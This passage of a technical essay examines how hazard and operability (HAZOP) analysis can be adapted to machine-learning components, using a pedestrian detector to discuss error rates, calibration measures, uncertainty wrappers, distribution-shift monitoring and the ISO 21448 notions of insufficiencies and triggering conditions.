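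Zendel and colleagues then tested whether these conditions make algorithms fail. They used stereo vision, in which a program estimates distances by matching points between images from two cameras. Experts judged 289 of the entries relevant to this task and marked where these hazards occurred in three public image sets. The researchers then ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted the pixels whose match was off by more than two pixels.

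In the two indoor sets, the error rate in the marked areas was 1.15 to 1.97 times the rate for whole images. Boxes of similar size at random places had about the same error rate as whole images, so the size of the areas did not explain the difference. The third set, of street scenes, gave erratic results because more than half of its pixels had no reference measurement. A follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017), compared nine algorithms and found that frames with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. The original test used conventional algorithms, so it shows that experts can predict difficult images, but not that the same images would be difficult for a learned detector.

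This method keeps deviations discrete and puts the error rate beside them. If $c$ stands for a condition, $P(c)$ for its share of the inputs and $\lambda_c$ for the error rate under that condition, the overall rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_c P(c)\,\lambda_c$$

provided that the conditions do not overlap and together cover all inputs. The pedestrian detector that misses 0.5% of frames by day and 3% after dark is a case with two conditions. A HAZOP can supply the list of conditions, and testing can supply the rates.

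However, the method does not remove the difficulty with the design intent. Darkness is a deviation only if the designers meant the car for daytime use alone. If they meant it to drive at night, darkness is part of the intent, even though the detector still misses six times as many frames at night as by day.

### Errors that the developers expected

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, sort the outputs of a learned component that contribute to a hazard into four "hazard contribution modes". The mode depends on whether the output is accurate or in error, and on whether the developers expected that performance from validation.

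An accurate output can be dangerous. For example, a lane-keeping system may correctly measure its distance from old lane markings that no longer apply, so the car strays into the next lane. If the test data contain no such markings, or if the testers count only whether the measurement is right, the error rate will not include this hazard.

An example of the unexpected mode with error is a detector missing a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, even though its average validation results were good. By contrast, most of the 360 misses an hour in the invented pedestrian detector example would be expected errors, because the developers measured that rate and accepted it. The category of expected errors is useful because ordinary HAZOP has no term for an unwanted event that everyone expects in normal operation.

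Smith and colleagues also distinguish accuracy on one input, where the output is either right or wrong, from classification accuracy, which is a frequency over many inputs. Their modes blur this distinction by defining expected performance by comparison with validation, which involves many inputs, but applying the label to individual outputs. One missed pedestrian cannot show whether a detector is performing worse than it did in validation. A worksheet meant to cover both kinds of accuracy needs separate rows for them.

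### Two rows for the pedestrian detector

A team could write one row about a single output of the pedestrian detector and another about its error rate. The detector's specification allows it to miss a visible pedestrian in up to 1% of frames.

| Guideword and deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" with "detection": the detector does not report a visible pedestrian | Camera or connector fault; misclassification | The car does not brake; possible collision | Tracker that remembers recent detections; radar; driver |
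| "More" with "misses": in use, the detector misses visible pedestrians in more than 1% of frames | More driving after dark; dirty lens; faulty software update | The deviation in the row above happens more often | Acceptance test; regular checks on labelled recordings |

The "no detection" row is a normal HAZOP entry. Without any statistics, the team can trace the effects of a missed pedestrian through the braking system to a collision and ask what would prevent the collision. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* likewise advises designers to treat any learned model as an unreliable component that may be wrong "for unknown reasons at unknown times", and to build the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do no harm.

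However, the row applies to every frame with a pedestrian in it, and its wording would be the same whether the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame in ten or one in a million. The row also doesn't show how often the car will depend on the radar or the driver, so the team cannot use it to judge whether those safeguards are adequate.

A single missed frame may not be dangerous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker stores objects that the detector has already found, and loses one only after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then lead to a crash. At an error rate of 1%, the pedestrian detector could miss 360 frames an hour. If the misses were isolated, such a tracker would never lose a pedestrian it had already found, but if they came in nine runs of 40 frames, it would lose one nine times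 an hour.

The team can deal with this by making the single-output deviation more specific. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception in automated driving, groups individual mistakes into patterns, such as all misses within 20 metres of the car. A HAZOP team could write one row for "no detection within 20 metres" and another for "no detection in nine consecutive frames". Both remain discrete events, and their consequences are clearer than those of one missed frame, but the team still has to find out how often they happen.

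### What it takes to say that a rate is too high

The "more misses" row is about how often errors occur. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) has a deviation of this kind for a pedestrian detector, in which the size or rate of its errors exceeds set bounds. A designer can set such bounds even though nobody can specify the right answer for every image, so they substitute for a detailed specification. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, gives opaque decision-making and the general lack of specified behaviour as the two reasons why hazard analysis of AI is "very difficult".

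The team has to name a distribution of inputs as well as a threshold. On the route with more driving after dark, the detector misses 1.75% of frames, so the row shows a deviation even though the detector has not changed. The row would show no deviation if the team had defined the rate over the original mix of driving, because the detector still meets its 1% limit on that mix. It is better to set separate limits for day and night and to treat "more driving after dark" as a separate deviation.

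Different measures of one model's error can give very different results. Dong and colleagues trained a classifier on the points in the unit square from the Siemens challenge, and it got 1.8% of the test points wrong. They also divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated the share of each cell that the classifier got wrong, which averaged 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raised the average to 0.49%, because the classifier made its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs were also most common.

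With a limit of 1%, this classifier would be in deviation by its test error but within specification by the weighted estimate. The weighted estimate is lower but not necessarily more accurate, because the method takes the classifier's majority answer as correct in any cell with no labelled example, which could hide errors. If a row contains only "error rate above 1%", the team can choose whichever measure gives the answer it wants.

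The error rate also depends on whether we count frames or people. Suppose 99 pedestrians each stay in view for 30 seconds, and a child who runs into the road is in view for one second. At ten frames a second, that makes 29,710 frames. If the detector misses the child in every frame and makes no other mistakes, it misses 10 frames, or 0.03%. This is well within the 1% limit, but the detector has missed one person in a hundred, and probably the one in most danger.

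The team also needs a sample before it can say that the deviation has occurred. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 frames that contain a pedestrian and finds 14 misses. The estimate is 1.4%, but if the frames were independent, a detector with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce at least 14 misses in about 13% of such tests. With 140 misses in 10,000 frames, the estimate is the same, but the chance of a result at least that bad falls to roughly one in 10,000. But neighbouring frames are far from independent, and 1,000 consecutive frames are only 100 seconds of film, perhaps with one or two people in it.

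Measuring the rate of missed pedestrians also requires knowing where the pedestrians were. A plant operator can read pressure from a gauge, but a car can't count the pedestrians it misses, because it would have to detect them first. People have to label recordings afterwards, or another sensor has to supply the pedestrians' positions. Dong and colleagues include this among the inherent difficulties of assessing a learned component's reliability.

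The "more misses" row would leave out most of the danger even if the rate were measured perfectly, because the 360 misses an hour are within the specification. The "no detection" row covers those misses but relies on an assumption about how many there will be. The "more misses" row is mainly useful for checking that assumption.

### A reliability target among the safeguards

A chemical engineer might well object to listing minimum classifier reliability as a safeguard in the vehicle worksheet. A safeguard is something already in place, such as an alarm or a relief valve. The acoustic guidance system qualifies because it can still guide the vehicle when the classifier is wrong. The minimum reliability entry only states how reliable the classifier should be, and deleting it would change nothing on the vehicle. It is as if DOE's team had listed "a pump that seldom fails" as the safeguard against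 pump failure.

Such an entry can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a team notes that a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, and then counts its 99% reliability as a safeguard that stops 99 out of 100 errors. The team would conclude that only 0.01% of inputs lead to an uncaught error, because it used the same fact twice.

Qi and colleagues can reply that their column is for mitigations, which they define as anything that makes a deviation less frequent or its consequences less serious. A more reliable classifier does make wrong values less frequent. Their column also contains instructions to developers, such as using deeper layers. It combines existing safeguards with actions still to be done, which an ordinary worksheet separates, and a reliability target makes sense as an action. Chambers separates them, listing the emergency stop button for the factory vehicle under existing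 safeguards and the proposal to test it in more environments under recommendations.

A broader reply is that the purpose of the study is to derive requirements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests a HAZOP, or something like it, to find all the ways a learned component could contribute to a hazardous event, so that the component's requirements are complete. In Dong and colleagues' procedure, a mitigation from the HAZOP may become a new safety property, and the team then repeats the HAZOP with that property included. A fault tree later supplies the number. Pai's limit for the no-entry sign detector also came from a safety assessment.

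This reply is persuasive where the study adds something to the requirement. In the vehicle worksheet, it adds the phrase "for critical objects". A classifier could have good average accuracy and still be poor at recognising the pipeline that the vehicle must not hit. Tracing wrong values to their consequences shows the team which mistakes the limit has to cover, which a test of overall accuracy would not do.

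The reply is weaker for the labelling row in HILLS. When someone has labelled images wrongly, developers can use the row's other mitigation, a check of the labels, to find the errors, but they can't correct labels by following "keep accuracy above X". The target also gives no value for X, so no result could miss it.

The order of work also changes when the study itself produces the requirement. In an ordinary HAZOP, the design intent exists before the team looks for departures from it. With a learned component, the team may need to trace the consequences of the "no detection" row before anyone can decide what error rate is tolerable. Until then the "more misses" row has no threshold, so the team has to write it on a second pass through the worksheet.

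## Treating low confidence and falling performance as deviations

A HAZOP team learns nothing from the "more misses" row until someone labels recordings. But most learned components also attach a confidence to each output, such as 0.95 for a reported pedestrian. Confidence looks more like a process parameter than an error rate does, because every output has a confidence value, the system can read it immediately, and it can be too high or too low.

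A team can judge a single temperature reading against a design range, but confidence has no such range. Although a confidence of 0.6 is low, it is the right value if the detector is correct on 60% of the outputs to which it gives that confidence.

### What the right confidence is

A typical classifier computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Its answer is the one with the largest number, and that number is its confidence. The model is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

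$$P(\text{output correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

For example, 80% of outputs with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A tester checks this by sorting labelled outputs into bands of similar confidence and plotting the share correct in each band against the band's average confidence. This calibration curve follows the diagonal if the model is calibrated. It lies below the diagonal where the model is overconfident and above it where the model is underconfident.

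The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in band $b$, $n$ is the total, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average confidence in the band, and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of its outputs that are correct. In an invented example, a tester labels 1,000 outputs.

| Average confidence | Outputs | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
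|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 too high | 0.030 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 255 | 0.85 | 0.05 too low | 0.015 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.20 too high | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.065, but it does not show the direction of the error. The value also depends on the choice of bands. If the tester merges the top two bands, their gaps partly cancel and the ECE drops to 0.035, although the model has not changed.

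The Brier score does not use bands. It is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its main measure of calibration. But the score also depends on accuracy. An underconfident model that is always right but states a confidence of only 0.9 scores 0.01, which is better than the 0.1875 scored by a perfectly calibrated model that guesses among four options with a confidence of 0.25.

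### Too much and too little confidence

A team could write three rows about the pedestrian detector's confidence.

| Guideword and deviation | Consequences | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Less" with "confidence": confidence is below 0.7 on one output | The car slows down or relies on radar | The output itself |
| "More" with "confidence": confidence is higher than warranted | The car relies on the detector when it should not | Many labelled outputs |
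| "Less" with "confidence": confidence is lower than warranted | Needless braking; a driver who learns to ignore warnings | Many labelled outputs |

The "below 0.7" row is an ordinary HAZOP deviation that either happens or does not. However, it may describe a detector that is working well, because the designer wants confidence to be low in fog.

One output cannot show that a confidence is higher or lower than warranted, unless the confidence is exactly 1 and the output is wrong. A calibrated detector is wrong on one in 20 outputs with confidence 0.95 and right on six in ten with confidence 0.6, so a single error at 0.95 or a single correct output at 0.6 is consistent with calibration. Both "warranted" rows are therefore rate deviations, like "more misses".

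*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a process engineering model that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. Each forecast is a range of concentrations, and the test is how often the measured concentration falls inside it. In the final model, the 50% ranges contained 88.3% of the measurements and the 95% ranges contained 99.0%, so the model was underconfident. Another version was overconfident at leak rates above 0.8 grams a second, where its 95% ranges frequently missed the measured values. Training data were sparse at the higher leak rates.

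Overly wide ranges are safer than overly narrow ones, but they can become useless. The final model's 95% ranges were on average 12.8 percentage points wide, and hydrogen in air becomes flammable at 4%, so an operator could easily see a range that includes both safe and flammable concentrations. All 14,694 test readings also came from just four experiments, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent readings.

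### Calibration results from 2025 and 2026

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image classifiers are underconfident on familiar images, although researchers had long considered neural networks overconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, classified 86.2% of the images in a standard test correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one constant fitted to labelled examples, reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 without changing any of its answers.

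Language models can state their confidence as a percentage when asked. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several models on 102 questions about charts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 both answered 97.1% correctly, with average stated confidence of 97.9% and 89.3% respectively. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 97.8% confidence but answered only 84.3% correctly. Stated confidence of about 98% was therefore close to GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy but more than 13 points above Gemini's. The questions were variants of only 34 originals, so small differences mean little.

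Calibration also depends on the task. When Sánchez gave GPT-5.6-sol harder questions about financial documents, its accuracy fell to 82.9%, even with only the relevant documents in the folder. Sánchez reports that the stated confidence of the models tested on these documents was the same whether their answers were right or wrong.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five models did worse than the 0.1875 of calibrated guessing. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the one with the best Brier score, but it trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by too little to show in three decimals. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a clearer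 case of accuracy without calibration. On a task of filling gaps in proofs, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had ECEs of 0.12 to 0.13, while Gemini 3 performed second best at the task but had an ECE of 0.27.

One model was also badly overconfident about research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its forecasts for the 87 conjectures that remained after checks averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%), and the ECE was 0.513. Selection may explain part of the gap, since a list of problems chosen for their high forecasts will tend to include those whose chances the model overestimated.

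The forecasts still helped to rank the problems. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures for which its confidence was at least 75%, but only five of the other 70. A HAZOP team could use such forecasts to decide which outputs a person should check first, but should not enter them as probabilities in a risk calculation.

### Noisy inputs and missing training data

A detector may be uncertain because the image is blurred, or because its training set had few images like this one. Researchers call uncertainty from noise aleatoric and uncertainty from missing data epistemic. The distinction matters for the action column, because adding training images will not remove the uncertainty caused by blur.

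A common way to separate them is to compare the predictions of several versions of the model, each with different parameters $\theta$:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the average prediction of all the versions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit when the probability of "yes" is 50% and 0 bits when the answer is certain. Suppose two versions of the detector examine an image. If both assign a 50% probability to a pedestrian, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric because each version is uncertain. If one version assigns 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic because each version is certain.

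*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that this split is too simple. The epistemic term only estimates how much the uncertainty would fall with more data, and the estimate can be far off. The split also depends on the model's input features. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how adding a second feature can separate two classes that overlapped, but leave more of the input space without examples. Adding a thermal camera to the car might make pedestrians in glare easy to distinguish in principle, but the uncertainty would then be epistemic instead of aleatoric, because the detector would need new training data to distinguish them.

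A model's confidence scores are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Training adjusts the scores on the training examples but does not ensure that they are sensible elsewhere. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. The classifier may confidently answer "dog" if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats.

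For one common family of networks, called ReLU networks, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence approaches 100% far from the data in almost every direction. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. An input that moves outward in a straight line eventually stays in one region. From there, the gap $g$ between the two highest scores keeps growing with distance. With two classes, the confidence is

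$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

which is 73% for a gap of 1 and 99.3% for a gap of 5. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because dividing the scores by a constant only slows the growth. The theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have an upper limit.

Experiments on images gave similar but less dramatic results. Hekler and colleagues tested classifiers on 97 altered versions of their standard test, with changes such as noise and blur, and found that confidence generally rose relative to accuracy. This made older models more overconfident, but it brought some newer ones closer to calibration because they had been underconfident. Temperature scaling became harmful under severe changes. At the most severe level, the ECE of one model, EVA, was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

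A manufacturer cannot easily choose a calibration method that works everywhere. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or patient population. Methods that improved calibration under these changes often made it worse on familiar images.

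### Uncertainty wrappers

An alternative is to estimate the chance of an error from the circumstances instead of the model's own scores. Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, developed a method for this called the uncertainty wrapper. It treats the model as a black box and bases its estimate on the model's limits, the quality of the input, and whether the model is being used within its intended scope. If the model recognises German traffic signs, a scope check might use GPS to confirm that the car is in Germany.

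Developers list factors that affect input quality, such as rain, darkness and a dirty lens. A decision tree then divides the inputs into groups with similar error rates, for example "dark and raining". The developers count each group's errors on labelled data that they did not use to build the tree, and calculate an upper bound on the group's error rate. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound at a stated level of confidence. A group with no errors in 200 independent images would have an upper bound of about 3.4% at 99.9% confidence.

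Each group is a condition with its own error rate, like day or night for the pedestrian detector. A HAZOP team can read the tree and check whether it includes the conditions that worry them. The wrapper also gives them a deviation that the system can detect immediately, such as "upper bound on the error rate above 1%".

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on series of ten images taken as a car approached a traffic sign. The recogniser misclassified 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the images so far reduced this to 5.57% on average and 3.69% by the tenth image. The wrapper used the recogniser's earlier answers as well as the weather and lens conditions. In 65.9% of cases, it gave an upper bound of 0.72% on the probability of error, at 99.9% confidence.

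Multiplying the uncertainties of successive images, as if the errors were independent, was the most overconfident of the methods compared, because rain or a dirty lens affects a whole series of images. The wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence on the test data.

The test favoured the wrapper in some respects. Groß and colleagues added the rain, dirt and other defects to the images artificially, and used the same nine kinds of defect for training and testing. They omitted the scope check because all the images were within the intended scope. The experiment therefore does not show how the wrapper would perform on an unlisted defect. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to flow cytometry, a technique for analysing cells. A new application in that field would need its own list of factors.

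### How performance falls

A calibrated detector with an acceptable error rate can become worse even if its parameters stay the same, because either the operational profile $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ or the indicator $I(x)$ in the integral for the error rate $\lambda$ can change.

When the car moves to a route with more driving after dark, the profile changes. This is an input shift, and it raised the rate in the earlier example from 1% to 1.75%. The right answers can also change. If the manufacturer decides that people on electric scooters should count as pedestrians, an output that used to be correct for an image of a scooter rider is now a miss. Researchers call this a concept shift.

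Sensor wear, such as a scratched lens, changes the image of a street but not the street itself or the right answer. Mathematically, this is another input shift. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) lists sensor inconsistencies alongside weather and lighting as common causes of such shifts, and warns that the shifts can make a model dangerously overconfident. Sensor wear has a different remedy, however, because a technician can replace a lens.

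A HAZOP team would recognise this pattern from heat exchangers, whose performance also declines gradually as deposits build up and crosses a limit at no obvious moment. But the detector's decline is visible only in labelled recordings.

### Eight hundred labelled cases

Suppose a detector's miss rate rises from $p_0 = 0.01$ to $p_1 = 0.02$. The team wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time if the rate is still 1%, and detects the rise 80% of the time if the rate is 2%. If the labelled cases are independent, the usual normal approximation gives the number required:

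$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. Substituting the rates gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.0995 + 0.842 \times 0.14}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 28.2^2 \approx 800$$

An exact calculation gives a number closer to 900, because misses come in whole numbers. The same formula applies to calibration. A tester needs about 150 labelled outputs with a stated confidence of 95% to detect that such outputs are correct only 90% of the time.

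Because neighbouring frames are not independent, the team needs about 800 separate encounters with pedestrians, not 800 frames. If people label 20 encounters a day, the test takes 40 days, and the detector misses twice as many pedestrians as it should throughout that time.

The delay is longer for better detectors. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% is also a doubling, but it takes about 80,000 cases to detect. Proving a low rate before release also takes many cases.

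Pooling recordings from many cars shortens the delay if all the cars have the same problem, such as a faulty update. It helps little with sensor wear. If one car in a fleet of 100 has a scratched lens and misses 2% of pedestrians, the fleet's miss rate rises only from 1% to 1.01%. Detecting that increase would take about six million cases.

A team that repeats the test on new recordings every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the detector never gets worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead describes a test that runs continuously, limits false alarms and aims to detect harmful shifts quickly. The test tracks the average loss since monitoring began, which reacts slowly after a long period of good performance. If the detector misses 1% of its first 10,000 cases and 2% of the next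 800, the average miss rate is still only 1.07%.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that labels may be unavailable when a model predicts events far in the future. For example, a hospital whose model predicts patients' health five years ahead would have to wait five years to count the model's errors.

### Monitors that watch the inputs

A monitor that checks only the inputs can respond faster because it needs no labels. It might compare the brightness of this week's images with that of the training images, or look for individual images that seem unlike the training data. The second task is called out-of-distribution detection.

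But such monitors do not measure the error rate. If the profile changes from $\mathrm{Op}_0$ to $\mathrm{Op}_1$ and the right answers stay the same, the error rate changes by

$$\Delta\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\,\big(\mathrm{Op}_1(x) - \mathrm{Op}_0(x)\big)\,dx$$

The monitor can estimate the difference between the profiles, but it has no access to $I(x)$, which marks where the detector is wrong. A move to a city with differently coloured buildings could change almost every image and leave the error rate at 1%. A few more pedestrians in dark clothes would hardly alter the image statistics but could raise the error rate. A concept shift may leave the inputs unchanged, in which case the monitor would detect nothing.

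Li and colleagues make a related criticism of detectors for single unfamiliar inputs. Many of these detectors use the classifier's own features or scores to check whether an input produces unusual features or an uncertain answer. This is not the same as checking whether the input comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a standard feature-based method to detect dogs. The training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Given one dog and one familiar image, the method rated the dog as more unusual only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

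Some newer monitors try to respond only to harmful shifts. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one that trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes another, for models that classify rows of a table. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to change its answers on a new batch of inputs while staying correct on a small set of familiar, labelled examples. If the new batch is also familiar, these aims conflict, and the model does worse on the labelled examples. They conflict less when the batch is unfamiliar, so the monitor raises an alarm when the model does unusually well on the labelled examples.

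In tests on 14 datasets, this monitor matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and had the best balance between detection and false alarms on harmless ones. The mathematical guarantee of detection is weaker than these results suggest, because it covers only very large shifts and its condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. The monitor receives no labels for the new batch, so it cannot detect when the right answers have changed but the inputs look the same.

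The role of input monitors is clearer if the team gives the deviation they detect a separate row. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by the European aviation regulator and the company Daedalean, any guarantee of performance requires a check that the inputs fit the intended distribution. A team could combine "other than" with "operational profile" and record the deviation "the inputs differ from those used to measure the error rate". A monitor can detect this without labels. After an alarm, the team knows that the 1% figure may no longer apply, but has to label new recordings to measure the current rate.

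## What can stand in the cause column

If new recordings confirm that the pedestrian detector misses 1% of frames, the team knows the error rate but not why the detector misses those particular frames. The "no detection" row gives "misclassification" as a cause, which mostly repeats the deviation. A HAZOP team normally looks for an earlier cause that someone could change.

### From faults to insufficiencies

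In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, a fault causes an error, and an error may lead to a failure. Simon Burton adapts this chain to learned components in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. In Burton's version, limitations in the training data or network design leave the trained model with an insufficiency, such as poor performance on images unlike its training examples. Certain inputs expose the insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output. A later processing step may catch the mistake, for example by checking the output against radar data. If nothing catches it and the system acts unsafely, it has violated a safety goal.

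The table compares a wrong constant in a valve controller with a pedestrian missed in low sun.

| Fault, error and failure | Valve controller | Burton's model | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the fault | Typing mistake | Cause of the insufficiency | Few training images with the sun in view |
| Fault | Wrong constant | Insufficiency | Poor recognition of pedestrians in glare |
| Activation | Program uses the constant | Triggering condition | Sun low and ahead of the car |
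| Error | Wrong valve position in memory | Wrong output | No pedestrian reported |
| Failure | Valve moves to the wrong place | Violation of a safety goal | Car does not brake |

The main difference is that Burton's model has an insufficiency in place of a fault. An engineer can find a fault, such as a wrong constant, by reading the program before the fault has caused any failure. Testers usually infer an insufficiency, such as poor recognition in glare, from the errors themselves, so the insufficiency is partly a summary of the errors it should explain.

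Burton applies the model to pedestrian detection in a table of errors, insufficiencies, causes and countermeasures. Three of its six rows list "lack of generalization" as the insufficiency. Two of those three also list the same causes, including an incomplete specification, and the same countermeasure during development, a balanced training set. A row on false alarms is more specific, because it lists spurious correlations in the training data as the cause. For example, if most training pictures of zebra crossings include a pedestrian, the detector may learn to report a pedestrian at every crossing. A developer can check for this by testing the detector on pictures of empty crossings.

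### An insufficiency and a triggering condition

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with hazards that arise in vehicles without any malfunction. Its companion standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, assumes that the intended functionality is safe, and HAZOP teams make much the same assumption about the design intent. ISO 21448 does not make this assumption. It covers systems whose hardware and software are sound but which behave dangerously because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly.

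A cause under this standard combines a functional insufficiency with a triggering condition. The insufficiency may lie in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or in performance, such as a sensor's limited range. The triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off the dangerous reaction. Harm requires both, for example low sun and a detector with poor recognition in glare.

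ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is "low accuracy of perception" or misclassification, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake. This description would make a poor entry in a cause column, because low accuracy is just a high error rate and the example does not name the circumstance. An analyst would still have to discover, say, that the sign stood on a bend, directly ahead of the car.

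ISO calls a triggering condition "potential" until someone has established that it can start the reaction. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) proposes a formal test, in which a generated scenario is a triggering condition if running it in a simulator makes the system violate a safety constraint at any point during the scenario. The yes-or-no result suits a worksheet. But if the simulation includes random sensor noise, a scenario might cause a violation in only one run out of ten, and a single run would probably miss it.

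ISO accepts that one could interpret insufficiencies as systematic faults, but says that they need different countermeasures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems by root cause, putting a detector that has lost sensitivity under ISO 26262 and light scattered by airborne particles under ISO 21448. Some causes are hard to assign to only one standard. A cracked lens that lets in moisture, which then condenses, involves both, and miscalibration due to ageing could go under either, depending on the analysis.

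### Isolated errors and weak regions

A team can name a triggering condition only if the errors have something in common. Cima and colleagues distinguish two situations in their report for the European aviation regulator. In the first, the image happens to fall at a point where the model's output jumps, and changing a single pixel might correct the error. The next frame is slightly different, so the model is no more likely than usual to get it wrong. In the second, the image belongs to a region of inputs where the model had little training data or the task is harder. The next frame probably belongs to the same region, so errors tend to come in runs, which makes them more dangerous.

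An isolated error may have no recognisable cause in the scene. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, trained a network to outline the liver in CT scans. They then changed each pixel of a scan slightly in the direction that increased the network's error. The change was hardly visible, but the outline became clearly worse. Such changes are unlikely to occur by chance, but they show that a model can produce very different outputs for two scans that a doctor would consider the same.

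Cima and colleagues relate isolated errors to aleatoric uncertainty and concentrated errors to epistemic uncertainty. This holds for regions with little training data, but not for regions where the task is inherently harder. Their report includes a photograph where a distant helicopter occupies one pixel out of 12 million, and no amount of training data would make that pixel recognizable as a helicopter. Elsewhere they give the more useful rule that developers should correct the training data if that removes the systematic errors, and otherwise identify the region and handle it another way.

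They also warn that good average performance can hide a weak region, so developers need to calculate average errors over subsets of the inputs.

### Nine misses out of ten

An average can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose the pedestrian detector has 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, and in 1% of them the sun is low and ahead of the car.

| Condition | Encounters | Miss rate | Misses | Share of all misses |
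|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |
| All others | 99,000 | 0.1% | 99 | 10% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1.0% | 999 | 100% |

A second detector that missed 1% of pedestrians under every condition would have almost the same overall miss rate, but the team could only write "misclassification" as the cause. For the first detector, the team can write "low sun ahead" as the cause of nine misses out of ten, and removing those misses would reduce the rate to about 0.1%.

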